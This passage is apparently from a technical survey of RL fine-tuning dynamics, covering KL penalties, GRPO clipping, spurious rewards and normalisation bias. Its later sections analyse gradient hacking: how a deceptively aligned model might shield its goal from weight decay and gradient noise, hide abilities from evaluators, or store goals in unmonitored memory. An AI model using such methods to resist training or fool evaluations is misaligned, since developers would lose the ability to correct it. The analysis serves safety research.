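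Even without the penalty, RL can limit how far the policy moves. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL that had no KL penalty. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter model for controlling a robot arm. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities.

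Shenfeld and colleagues' proposed explanation is that RL trains on the policy's own samples and so mostly strengthens answers that were already fairly likely. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.6. Keeping only the correct samples gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.92 nats from the reference. This is the closest policy that is always correct, and the limit of $\pi^*$ as $b$ goes to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on the rarer answer alone would move the model 2.3 nats.

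Under some technical conditions, policy-gradient training provably converges to the closest fully correct policy when rewards are 0 or 1. The proof describes training as repeatedly filtering the policy's samples and refitting the policy to the correct ones. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits behave somewhat differently, because they raise the logits of likelier correct answers more. In the example, by the time the policy is 99% correct, the two correct answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04. The distance is 1.02 nats, not far above the minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy, but the rarer answer has almost disappeared.

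Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to test whether learning from the policy's own samples was responsible. A method that learned only from the policy's own correct answers moved the policy about as little as full RL did. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but where none of the examples came from the policy, resembled supervised fine-tuning.

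In a small image-classification task, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models it explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning on the small task caused even less forgetting than RL when the training labels were constructed to be as close as possible to the original model's outputs. The paper does not establish why KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

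This implicit closeness doesn't replace a penalty when the reward is flawed. Gao and colleagues also trained on the policy's own samples without an explicit penalty. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps until the policies over-optimised the proxy reward.

### Loss of diversity

Researchers disagree about whether the usual KL penalty protects diversity. The penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$, rather than the forward divergence, $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse form when the policy can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, because the policy then gains more by concentrating on a few reliable answers than by covering all the correct ones. The paper cites experiments in which other divergences improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance of at least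 one correct answer in several attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reverse form.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum itself often lacks diversity. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of their reference probabilities whatever the penalty's strength, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer stays a thousand times rarer. A weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. At $b=0.01$, if one answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0.9, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is 22,026 times what it was under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues find similar concentration with the forward divergence when the penalty is weak or the rewards are equal.

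Both explanations can be right, since a policy may fail to match its ideal distribution and that distribution may also be narrow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. For example, the gradient steps that nearly eliminated the rarer correct answer involved no penalty.

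Both groups therefore change the reward. One divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to all the high-reward answers. According to the formula, an answer a thousand times rarer than another needs an extra reward of $b\log1000$, or 0.69 at $b=0.1$, to become as likely. Their method improved diversity and performance in language models and molecule-generating models, with either form of the KL divergence. But such a change also removes the protection against rare exploits, because they get high rewards just as rare good answers do.

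## What clipping and normalisation do when rewards carry little information

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually still use clipping to limit how far the policy moves in each round of training. When rewards carry little information about which answers are good, clipping can steer training by itself.

### The group-relative update

Much RL for reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a critic. The model writes $G$ answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage from the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

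$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, those 4 get an advantage of 1.73 and the other 12 get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all answers earn the same reward, the problem contributes nothing.

Training often makes several updates from each batch of answers. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. For each token, GRPO therefore computes the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

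$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest limit. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, a token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and $\rho$ is already above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and $\rho$ is already below 0.8.

### How a push survives random rewards

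Suppose a coin flip decides each reward. Every policy then earns the same average reward, so the true gradient is zero. The advantages also average zero, even after division by $\sigma$, because the rewards don't depend on the answers.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping can leave an average push even when rewards are random. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. That update changes the probabilities, so in later updates from the same batch some ratios fall outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Between the limits, the pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping drops the updates with positive advantages and keeps those with negative ones, so the average push is downwards. Below 0.8, it does the reverse, and the average push is upwards.

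The clipping limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. In Shao and colleagues' example, the upper limit is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.85, which it can never reach, and 0.024 for a token with probability 0.02.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and noise shifts the rarer token's logit up or down by 0.23 with equal chance. An upward shift raises its probability to 0.182, above the upper limit of 0.18, so clipping pushes it back down. A downward shift lowers it to 0.123, still above the lower limit of 0.12, so nothing pushes it back up. The likelier token stays within its limits in both cases, so the net effect is that the rarer token becomes rarer on average. A shift of 0.3 takes the rarer token past its limit in either direction, but the downward push is about 1.5 times as strong as the upward one.

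Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this bias in a problem with two equally good actions. GRPO was biased towards whichever action was more likely at the start, whereas the plain policy gradient was not biased towards either.

The upper limit works against rare tokens and the lower limit protects them, so developers can adjust the effect by setting the two limits separately, as *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* recommends. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit.

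When rewards are random, every policy has the same expected reward, so clipping can change the direction of training but cannot increase the expected reward. The change helps the designers only if the model's most likely behaviour is also its best.

### Better scores from coin flips

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. They tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

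| Training rewards an answer if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, while both 7-billion-parameter OLMo models improved significantly with correct ones. Every reward except the random one clearly improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models.

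Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. This estimate is rough because the model may use code more often on easier problems.

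Prompting for the habit also changed scores. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

To test whether clipping caused the gains, they deleted it from the loss in one set of runs. In two others, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers was used for only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1, so nothing is clipped. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, and average token probability stayed about constant instead of rising. But the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping deleted varied greatly between random seeds, with some reaching high scores. The results therefore support the clipping explanation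 but do not show that clipping alone caused the gains.

### Memorised problems and understated baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem this way.

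They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its ability. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that most of the gain from random and incorrect rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition, which postdates all their models.

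Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation. But novelty isn't the only difference between long arithmetic expressions and competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Contamination also doesn't explain why random rewards shift the model in any particular direction. Clipping or something else may make the model's most likely answers even more likely, with contamination determining what the model gains from that.

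Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, greatly lowers the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restores the accuracy it has without the template. Shao and colleagues found that putting meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem raised accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

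Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that understated baselines may have inflated the gains in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. A LessWrong post, *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, makes the same critique. A commenter there objected that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training equally. Testing the model before and after training under the same improved conditions would show whether it does.

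### Is clipping strong enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the clipping explanation. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and random rewards, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. The paper calculates that, for typical settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found.

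The size comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction can be systematic. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, but a correction that always points the same way grows in proportion to the number of updates. Such a correction, if it were one seventeenth as large as the noise, would overtake it after about $17^2$, or 289, updates.

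Experiments with random rewards have produced conflicting results. Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely, left accuracy flat. Because GRPO's results differ so much between seeds, a few runs can't establish the average effect of clipping.

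*Exploration vs Exploitation* found that clipping affects entropy, which fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. Random rewards can change entropy even without clipping, through a second-order effect like those of minibatch noise. For a choice between two tokens, random shifts of equal size up and down in a logit raise the average entropy if the more likely token has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in some where it fell, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains.

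The paper proposes instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a problem are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage, before division by the spread, of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

and random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. The remaining average signal is therefore zero, however strong the model is. The variance of the loss is a quarter of the same expression, so it does shrink when nearly all answers are right. This can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy should rise.

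The paper's experiments still weaken the claim that only contaminated Qwen models benefit from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, also improved. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. But the paper reports signs of contamination in both the Llama base model and the teacher, so contamination could still explain the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained little, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly.

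In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to clipping bias and add that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Dividing by length and by spread

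Normalisation can distort training even when rewards are accurate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies two biases in GRPO, one of which depends on answer length. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Among correct answers, tokens in short ones get more credit than tokens in long ones.

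On hard problems, this can reward long wrong answers. Suppose a policy gives a 1,000-token correct answer 10% of the time, a 100-token wrong answer 45% of the time and a 1,000-token wrong answer 45% of the time. The table gives the average push on each answer's logit, treating each answer as a single choice.

| Answer | Without division by length | With division by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.30 | +0.00044 |
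| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.15 | −0.00089 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.15 | +0.00046 |

The overall scale matters little, since the learning rate can compensate for it. But dividing by length penalises the short wrong answer heavily, which frees probability for both the correct answer and the long wrong one, and the long wrong one gains slightly more.

Answers often get longer during RL for reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the length bias may explain part of this growth, which many people attribute to the model learning to think for longer. It finds the same bias in several open implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that the growth comes largely from training on wrong answers. In its experiments, a related method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer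 outputs than one that trained only on correct answers.

Dividing by the spread changes how much each problem counts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the spread is $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gradient of the success rate with respect to the logit of success is $\sigma^2$. GRPO divides this by $\sigma$, which leaves $\sigma$. A problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts a fifth as much as one it solves half the time, instead of a twenty-fifth. In effect, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate.

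This extra weight need not be harmful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 problems with realistic difficulties, and GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99% within 150 steps. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, whereas problems in a real model share parameters, so extra weight on some can worsen results on others.

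Dividing by the spread also amplifies mistakes in the reward. If the model answers a problem correctly 16 times and the checker wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, instead of −0.94 without the division. The same amplification may explain why random rewards still worked when Shao and colleagues gave each answer only a 0.1% chance of a reward. Fewer than 2% of groups then contain a rewarded answer, but that answer usually gets an advantage of 3.87.

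The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. Correcting the length bias doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of training on correct and on incorrect answers with the corrected method and found the same trends.

### A random-reward control

A rising score after RL is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control and testing several model families. The control run would use the same starting model, problems, prompts and number of updates, but rewards unrelated to the answers. Because results differ so much between seeds, both the real and the control training need several runs.

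Assigning rewards by coin flip removes the link between answers and rewards, but it also produces mixed rewards on problems where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each problem would avoid this, because each group of rewards would keep its mean and spread. The test problems should be newer than the model, and the untrained model should get the best available prompt.

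On MATH-500, the difference between correct and random rewards was only 7.7 points, but this may understate how much mathematics the correct rewards taught, because the two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose and stayed high. With correct rewards, it rose at first and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words.

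## Weight decay and gradient noise as obstacles to gradient hacking

None of the models discussed so far tried to influence their own training. Some AI safety researchers worry that a more capable model might, in which case weight decay and gradient noise would act on a model that resists change.

The worry concerns mesa-optimisers, learned models that themselves pursue an objective, which can differ from the one they were trained on. A mesa-optimiser is deceptively aligned if it has a different objective but performs well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change it.

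*Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) suggested that such a model could behave in ways that make gradient descent preserve its goal. For example, it might check whether its goal still meets some criterion and fail badly if not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent should leave the goal alone, and the model would never have to fail. In the scenario that concerned Hubinger most, the model uses the rest of training to turn its deceptive reasoning into fixed habits, which are harder to detect, and developers inspect it for deception only once, after training. He proposed inspecting the model throughout training instead.

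Researchers still lack convincing evidence that any model has engaged in gradient hacking in supervised training, so most of the debate is about what gradient descent would allow.

### Why a threat does not stop gradient descent

Gradient descent responds only to the slope of the loss at the current weights. If a smooth loss slopes upwards as a weight increases, it slopes downwards as the weight decreases, so a model can't make the loss slope upwards in both directions.

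If the model fails only after its goal has moved a certain distance, the threat of failure doesn't affect the gradient before that point, so it doesn't hold the goal in place. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that training takes finite steps and will eventually cross the threshold. A penalty that grows smoothly with distance does oppose the change, but training can then lower the loss by weakening the penalty. Hubinger has since said that he no longer endorses the example.

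Weight decay can also weaken the goal without triggering the check. If the check compares a goal weight with a copy stored elsewhere in the network, decay shrinks both by the same fraction, so they stay equal.

A small calculation shows how training can disarm a threat. Suppose a network's loss is the weighted average of the losses of two parts. The good part has no loss. The hostile part has a share $s$ of the network and a loss of $c/s^2$, so it does worse as its share shrinks. The total loss is then

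$$s\cdot\frac{c}{s^2}=\frac{c}{s}$$

which falls as $s$ grows. If training adjusted only $s$, the hostile part would take over the network, although the good part alone would have no loss. But the size of the threat, $c$, also depends on weights that training can change. At $c=0.1$ and $s=0.5$, the loss gradient pushes $c$ down five times as hard as it pushes $s$ up. By the time $c$ reaches zero, $s$ has risen only from 0.50 to 0.51.

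### Cancelling weight decay

While a model can still reduce its loss, the loss gradient is the main threat to a goal that worsens performance. Near the minimum, the average gradient is close to zero, and the remaining pressure comes from weight decay and the bias towards simple solutions. This pressure may act on a deceptively aligned model's goal even earlier, because the model performs as well as it can whatever its goal is, and changing the goal would barely change the loss.

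To hold all its weights in place against decay under plain SGD, a model would need a gradient of $-\lambda\theta_i$ on each weight $\theta_i$. It would have this if its training loss took the form

$$L=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2+B$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $B$ is a constant.

This condition is very hard to meet. Take a million weights of size 0.02 and a decay of 0.1. The squares of the weights add up to 400, so shrinking all the weights by 1% must raise the loss by about 0.4. In the longest pretraining run of Han and colleagues, using ten times the usual decay raised validation loss by only about 0.1. For a billion weights of the same size, the required increase would be about 400, while a language model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. A model could instead arrange the right slope only at its current weights and let the loss level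 off nearby, but then a small change in the weights would end the protection.

Even if a model met the condition exactly, gradient noise would move its weights. The extra term cancels decay at every weight size, so nothing brings a weight back after noise displaces it. For the weights to be stable, the loss gradient must push them up more strongly than decay pulls them down when they shrink, and less strongly when they grow. Useful circuits often have this property without any gradient hacking, because they settle where their benefit to the loss balances decay.

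AdamW makes it much easier for the gradient to balance weight decay. As calculated earlier, a weight of 0.02 needs an average gradient only 0.2% of the gradient's typical size. If that typical size is 0.00003, the million weights can hold their values even if shrinking them all by 1% would raise the loss by only 0.000012, which is too small for any ordinary evaluation to detect.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, noise still makes each of these weights fluctuate by about 0.04, twice its average value. But the fluctuations partly cancel across a circuit. If the circuit adds up a thousand such weights and their fluctuations are independent, the average values contribute 20 to the sum and the fluctuations about 1.2.

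The same rescaling helps training remove a slightly harmful circuit. An average gradient of 0.2% in the other direction would push the weight through zero to −0.02. Under AdamW, small but consistent effects on the loss can therefore determine whether a circuit survives. Decay matters most for circuits with even smaller effects.

### Blocking the gradient

Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises an attempt to design an example of gradient hacking by hand. The proposed network has an honest part that does the task, a hostile part with its own goal, and a mechanism that spoils the network's output when the hostile part does badly at that goal. Training could then lower the loss by making the hostile part better at its goal.

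This works only if training can't change the stored goal or the spoiling mechanism. Otherwise, the goal drifts towards something easier until it is trivial, and training disables the mechanism. Gao considers several kinds of protection:

- The network could use operations built into its architecture, which training doesn't change.
- It could pass information through a function that blocks gradients, such as a staircase, or exploit rounding errors.
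- Another useful part of the network could depend on the protected part.
- The network could multiply the protected part's output by zero, but then that part would have no influence.

The group found neither a working example nor a proof that none exists.

Blocking the gradient protects weights from the loss, but weight decay still shrinks them. Suppose a network stores the value 1 and reads it through a staircase function with a flat step from 0.95 to 1.05, where the gradient is zero. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the stored value falls off the step after about 1,700 updates, and no gradient brings it back. Developers could also find such weights with little computation, because they shrink by exactly the fraction that weight decay sets.

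### Redundant circuits

A commenter on Gao's post proposed that, "if we ignore regularization", redundancy could protect hostile circuits. Suppose two separate circuits can each make the network produce the hostile output. Changing a weight in only one doesn't change the output, so the gradient of every weight in both circuits should be close to zero.

Gao replied with a short proof. Let a smooth function $C(x,y)$ combine the outputs of two copies of a circuit. To protect both copies whenever they agree, both partial derivatives must be zero at every point where $x=y$. But when both outputs change together, the chain rule gives

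$$\frac{d}{dx}C(x,x)=\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial C}{\partial y}=0$$

so $C(x,x)$ has the same value for every $x$. As long as the copies agree, their shared output can't affect what the network does.

In *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*, Gao uses a similar pair of modules to contrast genetic algorithms with gradient descent. A genetic algorithm tries random changes and keeps those that work. It would rarely change both modules in matching ways, so a network could protect them from change by failing when they disagree. Gradient descent, however, updates both modules in the same step.

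The commenter answered that redundancy needs no special combining function. In an animal classifier, one hostile circuit could spoil the estimate of an animal's leg count and another could spoil the estimate of its size. If both circuits act on the same trigger and either error is enough to spoil the classification, repairing only one doesn't help.

Both sides have a point. Let the two circuits have strengths $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and let the loss on inputs with the trigger be

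$$1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

At $a=b=1$, both partial derivatives are zero, so redundancy protects the circuits even though removing both would reduce the loss from 1 to 0. Gao's proof shows that redundancy cannot protect them at every shared value of $a$ and $b$. In this example, a gradient appears as soon as both strengths fall below 1.

If every example contains the trigger, plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1 reduces the strengths of both circuits to zero in about 256 steps. Decay alone would leave 77% of each after the same number of steps. Decay moves the circuits off the flat point, and the loss gradient then causes most of the decline, so the commenter's argument depends on excluding regularisation. If only one example in a thousand contains the trigger, the loss gradient adds little at first, and the circuits fade about as slowly as they would under decay alone.

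Another commenter on Hubinger's post had tried something similar. They trained a digit classifier to mistake one digit for another, for example a 3 for an 8, and to have zero gradients on both digits. They hoped the mistake would survive fine-tuning on correct labels, but fine-tuning removed it. This is weak evidence, since the commenter was writing from memory and had not tried hard to protect the mistake.

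### Making the rest of the network depend on the goal

A model could also protect its goal by making useful computations depend on it. Suppose the network needs the number 2 and computes it by adding a thousand hostile weights and dividing by a constant. Any change to the sum would harm performance. Training would probably eventually replace this arrangement with a simpler way to compute 2.

Even if the arrangement lasted, it would protect only the sum. The thousand weights can change in 999 independent directions without affecting the sum. Decay shrinks the differences between the weights until they are all equal, which erases any information those differences encoded.

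Some researchers therefore argue that gradient hacking could last only if it came from the same general ability that makes the model perform well, a condition they call coupling. A training step that removed the ability to gradient hack would then also raise the loss. Weight decay would be no more of an obstacle to gradient hacking than to any useful circuit, because the loss gradient would maintain the necessary weights in both cases.

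But this kind of coupling protects an ability, not necessarily the tendency to use it. A model that sometimes fails on purpose has a higher loss than an equally able model that doesn't, so training can remove the tendency and keep the ability unless the two are inseparable.

A similar problem arises when a model first starts to gradient hack. Its weights are still close to weights that don't produce this behaviour, and if the behaviour worsens performance, the loss gradient pushes the model back towards them. The model would therefore have to be very capable before its first attempt, which also makes gradient hacking hard to test in small networks.

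### Where real optimisers differ from ideal gradient descent

Five properties of idealised gradient descent make gradient hacking difficult in supervised learning. Real optimisers have each property only approximately.

| Property | What it prevents | Exceptions in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every weight changes at once, according to its own effect on the loss | Shielding one part of the network by making another part fail | Operations that block gradients, and gradients that round to zero |
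| The step follows the steepest way down | Offering an improvement elsewhere in return for leaving a circuit alone | Badly curved regions, where some directions improve very slowly |
| Earlier steps have no influence | Accepting a higher loss now in return for a lower loss later | Momentum and Adam's running averages |
| Only first derivatives count | Threats that depend on several weights changing together | Second-order effects of finite steps and minibatch noise |
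| Only the slope at the current point counts | Threats based on a nearby cliff in the loss | Finite steps that cross the cliff, and clipping that limits the response |

Weight decay makes several of these exceptions less useful to a gradient hacker. For example, a model might have such large weights that clipped gradients take a long time to change them, but gradient clipping doesn't limit AdamW's decay. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight of 100 loses 0.003 per step, about ten times as much as the rescaled gradient can normally restore.

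A model might also raise the loss on some examples in a batch and lower it on others, so that the gradients on its protected weights cancel. Developers would find this harder to detect than weights with no gradient on any example. But the average gradient on the protected weights would still be zero, so nothing would counteract weight decay. Gradient noise would also change the weights wherever the cancellation was imperfect.

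### Circuits that training uses rarely or never

A circuit that the network uses on most examples gets a lot of gradient noise, but the loss gradient corrects the damage from that noise.

Noise can do more harm to a circuit that examples affect only occasionally. If an example affects the circuit once every 10,000 steps, Adam's average of squared gradients almost vanishes in between, so Adam divides the new gradient by a very small number. At the default settings, a single example then moves each weight by about 32 times the learning rate over the following steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, this is 0.0095, almost regardless of the gradient's size, provided it is well above Adam's small constant. Over the 10,000 steps between examples, weight decay removes only about 0.005 from a weight of 0.02.

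Rare examples that always push a weight in the same direction can sustain it at about 0.03, while those that push it in random directions gradually replace its value with a random one of about 0.013. It would therefore be hard for a model to preserve precise information in a circuit that training disturbs only occasionally.

If no training example produces a gradient on a circuit, only weight decay changes its weights. As calculated earlier, decay removes most of the circuit during a long pretraining run and almost none of it during fine-tuning.

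A deceptively aligned model might use its goal on every training input as a reason to perform well. The loss gradient would then support the circuits involved. Alternatively, the goal might matter only when the model recognises that training is over. The goal's circuits could then stay inactive throughout training, like the planted backdoors that survived safety training.

### Goal drift under weight decay

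Even if a model uses its goal constantly, training may change what the goal is. Many different goals would give a deceptive model the same reason to perform well, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. On AI safety forums, some researchers have argued that weight decay would therefore move the model towards goals it can represent more simply. If a network can represent staples more simply than paperclips, a model with the goal of making paperclips might end up with the goal of making staples.

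Pursuing the training objective for its own sake might be simpler still, because the model would no longer need a separate goal or the reasoning that connects that goal to good performance. Critics reply that the training objective may itself be complicated to represent, while a goal built from concepts the model already needs may add very little complexity. And once the model reaches the simplest available goal, the drift stops, so the model could remain deceptive.

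The same argument applies to a model whose goal is exactly what its designers intended. If a simpler goal leads to the same behaviour in training, weight decay can move the model towards that goal instead. This would not worsen performance on the training objective, but it could make the model much worse at pursuing the intended goal.

Supporters of the argument cite the cleanup phase of grokking, in which weight decay helped remove a memorised solution. But decay favours small weights, which may not correspond to goals that are simple to describe. Suppose a model's motivation to perform well is $w_1+1.1w_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on paperclips and $w_2$ is the weight on staples, and training keeps the total at 1. A model that starts with weights $(1,\,0)$ drifts towards $(0.45,\,0.50)$, the solution with the smallest norm, where paperclips still supply 45% of the motivation. If the network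 represented each goal as a product of weights, the staple goal could replace the paperclip goal completely.

In this example, the remaining distance to the final mixture shrinks at the same rate as an unsupported weight. With a decay of 0.1, paperclips would supply 57% of the motivation after 100,000 pretraining steps at an average learning rate of 0.00015. After 10,000 fine-tuning steps at 0.00001, they would still supply more than 99%. A model probably has to be quite capable before it can be deceptive, so there may be little pretraining left for its goal to drift.

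If drift is fast enough, a model that learned to deceive people before it learned to preserve its goal could lose the goal while waiting for a chance to act on it. Such a model might do better to reveal its goal and bargain with its developers. Access to unmonitored external memory would weaken this incentive, because the model could store its goal outside its weights, where weight decay wouldn't affect it.

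### Evidence from tamper-resistant models

Attempts to make safeguards survive fine-tuning give some indirect evidence about gradient hacking. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights to resist them. An early version of the paper claimed that the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but a later version claims hundreds.

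Other defences also look weaker when outsiders test them. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

These results matter for a model that hides a dangerous ability in order to pass a safety evaluation. Developers can fine-tune the model on correct answers to bring the ability out, and the model would have to resist this training. Developers who build tamper-resistant models have a much easier task, because they can simulate the fine-tuning in advance, compute how each weight affects the outcome and set the weights accordingly. A model can influence its training only through its activations and outputs. If developers can't find weights that resist more than several hundred steps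 of fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

This argument is limited because nobody has shown that more resistant weights don't exist, and a far more capable model might find them. Developers also need correct answers to train on, which they may not have for the abilities that worry them most.

Weight decay is unlikely to explain why the safeguards failed. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 500 steps shrink a weight by only 0.05%, so the failure must be due almost entirely to the loss gradient. Randomness may have contributed. In independent tests of two defences, small changes to the evaluation, such as allowing randomness in the fine-tuning, could make the defences much less effective. This may be because a defence prepared for particular sequences of updates fails on others. If so, minibatch sampling could hinder gradient hacking just by making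 training harder to predict.

In reinforcement learning, a model has more influence over its training, because its own outputs determine what it trains on. In 2026, *Exploration Hacking* reported that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could often prevent it from recovering a hidden ability, although a different training method quickly recovered it.

### How much protection decay and noise give

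Weight decay and gradient noise are serious obstacles to a hostile circuit that depends on having no gradient for a long time. Weight decay shrinks the circuit's weights, and gradient noise disturbs them whenever a training example gives them a nonzero gradient. Staircases, exact redundancy and cancellation within a batch are therefore poor ways to protect a goal during a long pretraining run.

Weight decay and gradient noise are much weaker obstacles to a goal that contributes even slightly to good performance, because under AdamW a very small gradient can sustain the weights that support the goal. They also have little effect over a short training run. A model that became deceptive late in training could keep its goal through fine-tuning without any gradient hacking, as long as the fine-tuning examples did not push against that goal.

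Developers could use stronger decay, but it would also weaken circuits that aren't hostile. To halve an unsupported weight in 10,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, they would need a decay of about 6.9, nearly seventy times the usual value. Under AdamW, holding a weight at 0.02 would then take an average gradient of 14% of the gradient's typical size, compared with 0.2% at the usual decay. Along with any hidden goal, the model would lose rare facts and perhaps its refusals of rare dangerous requests.
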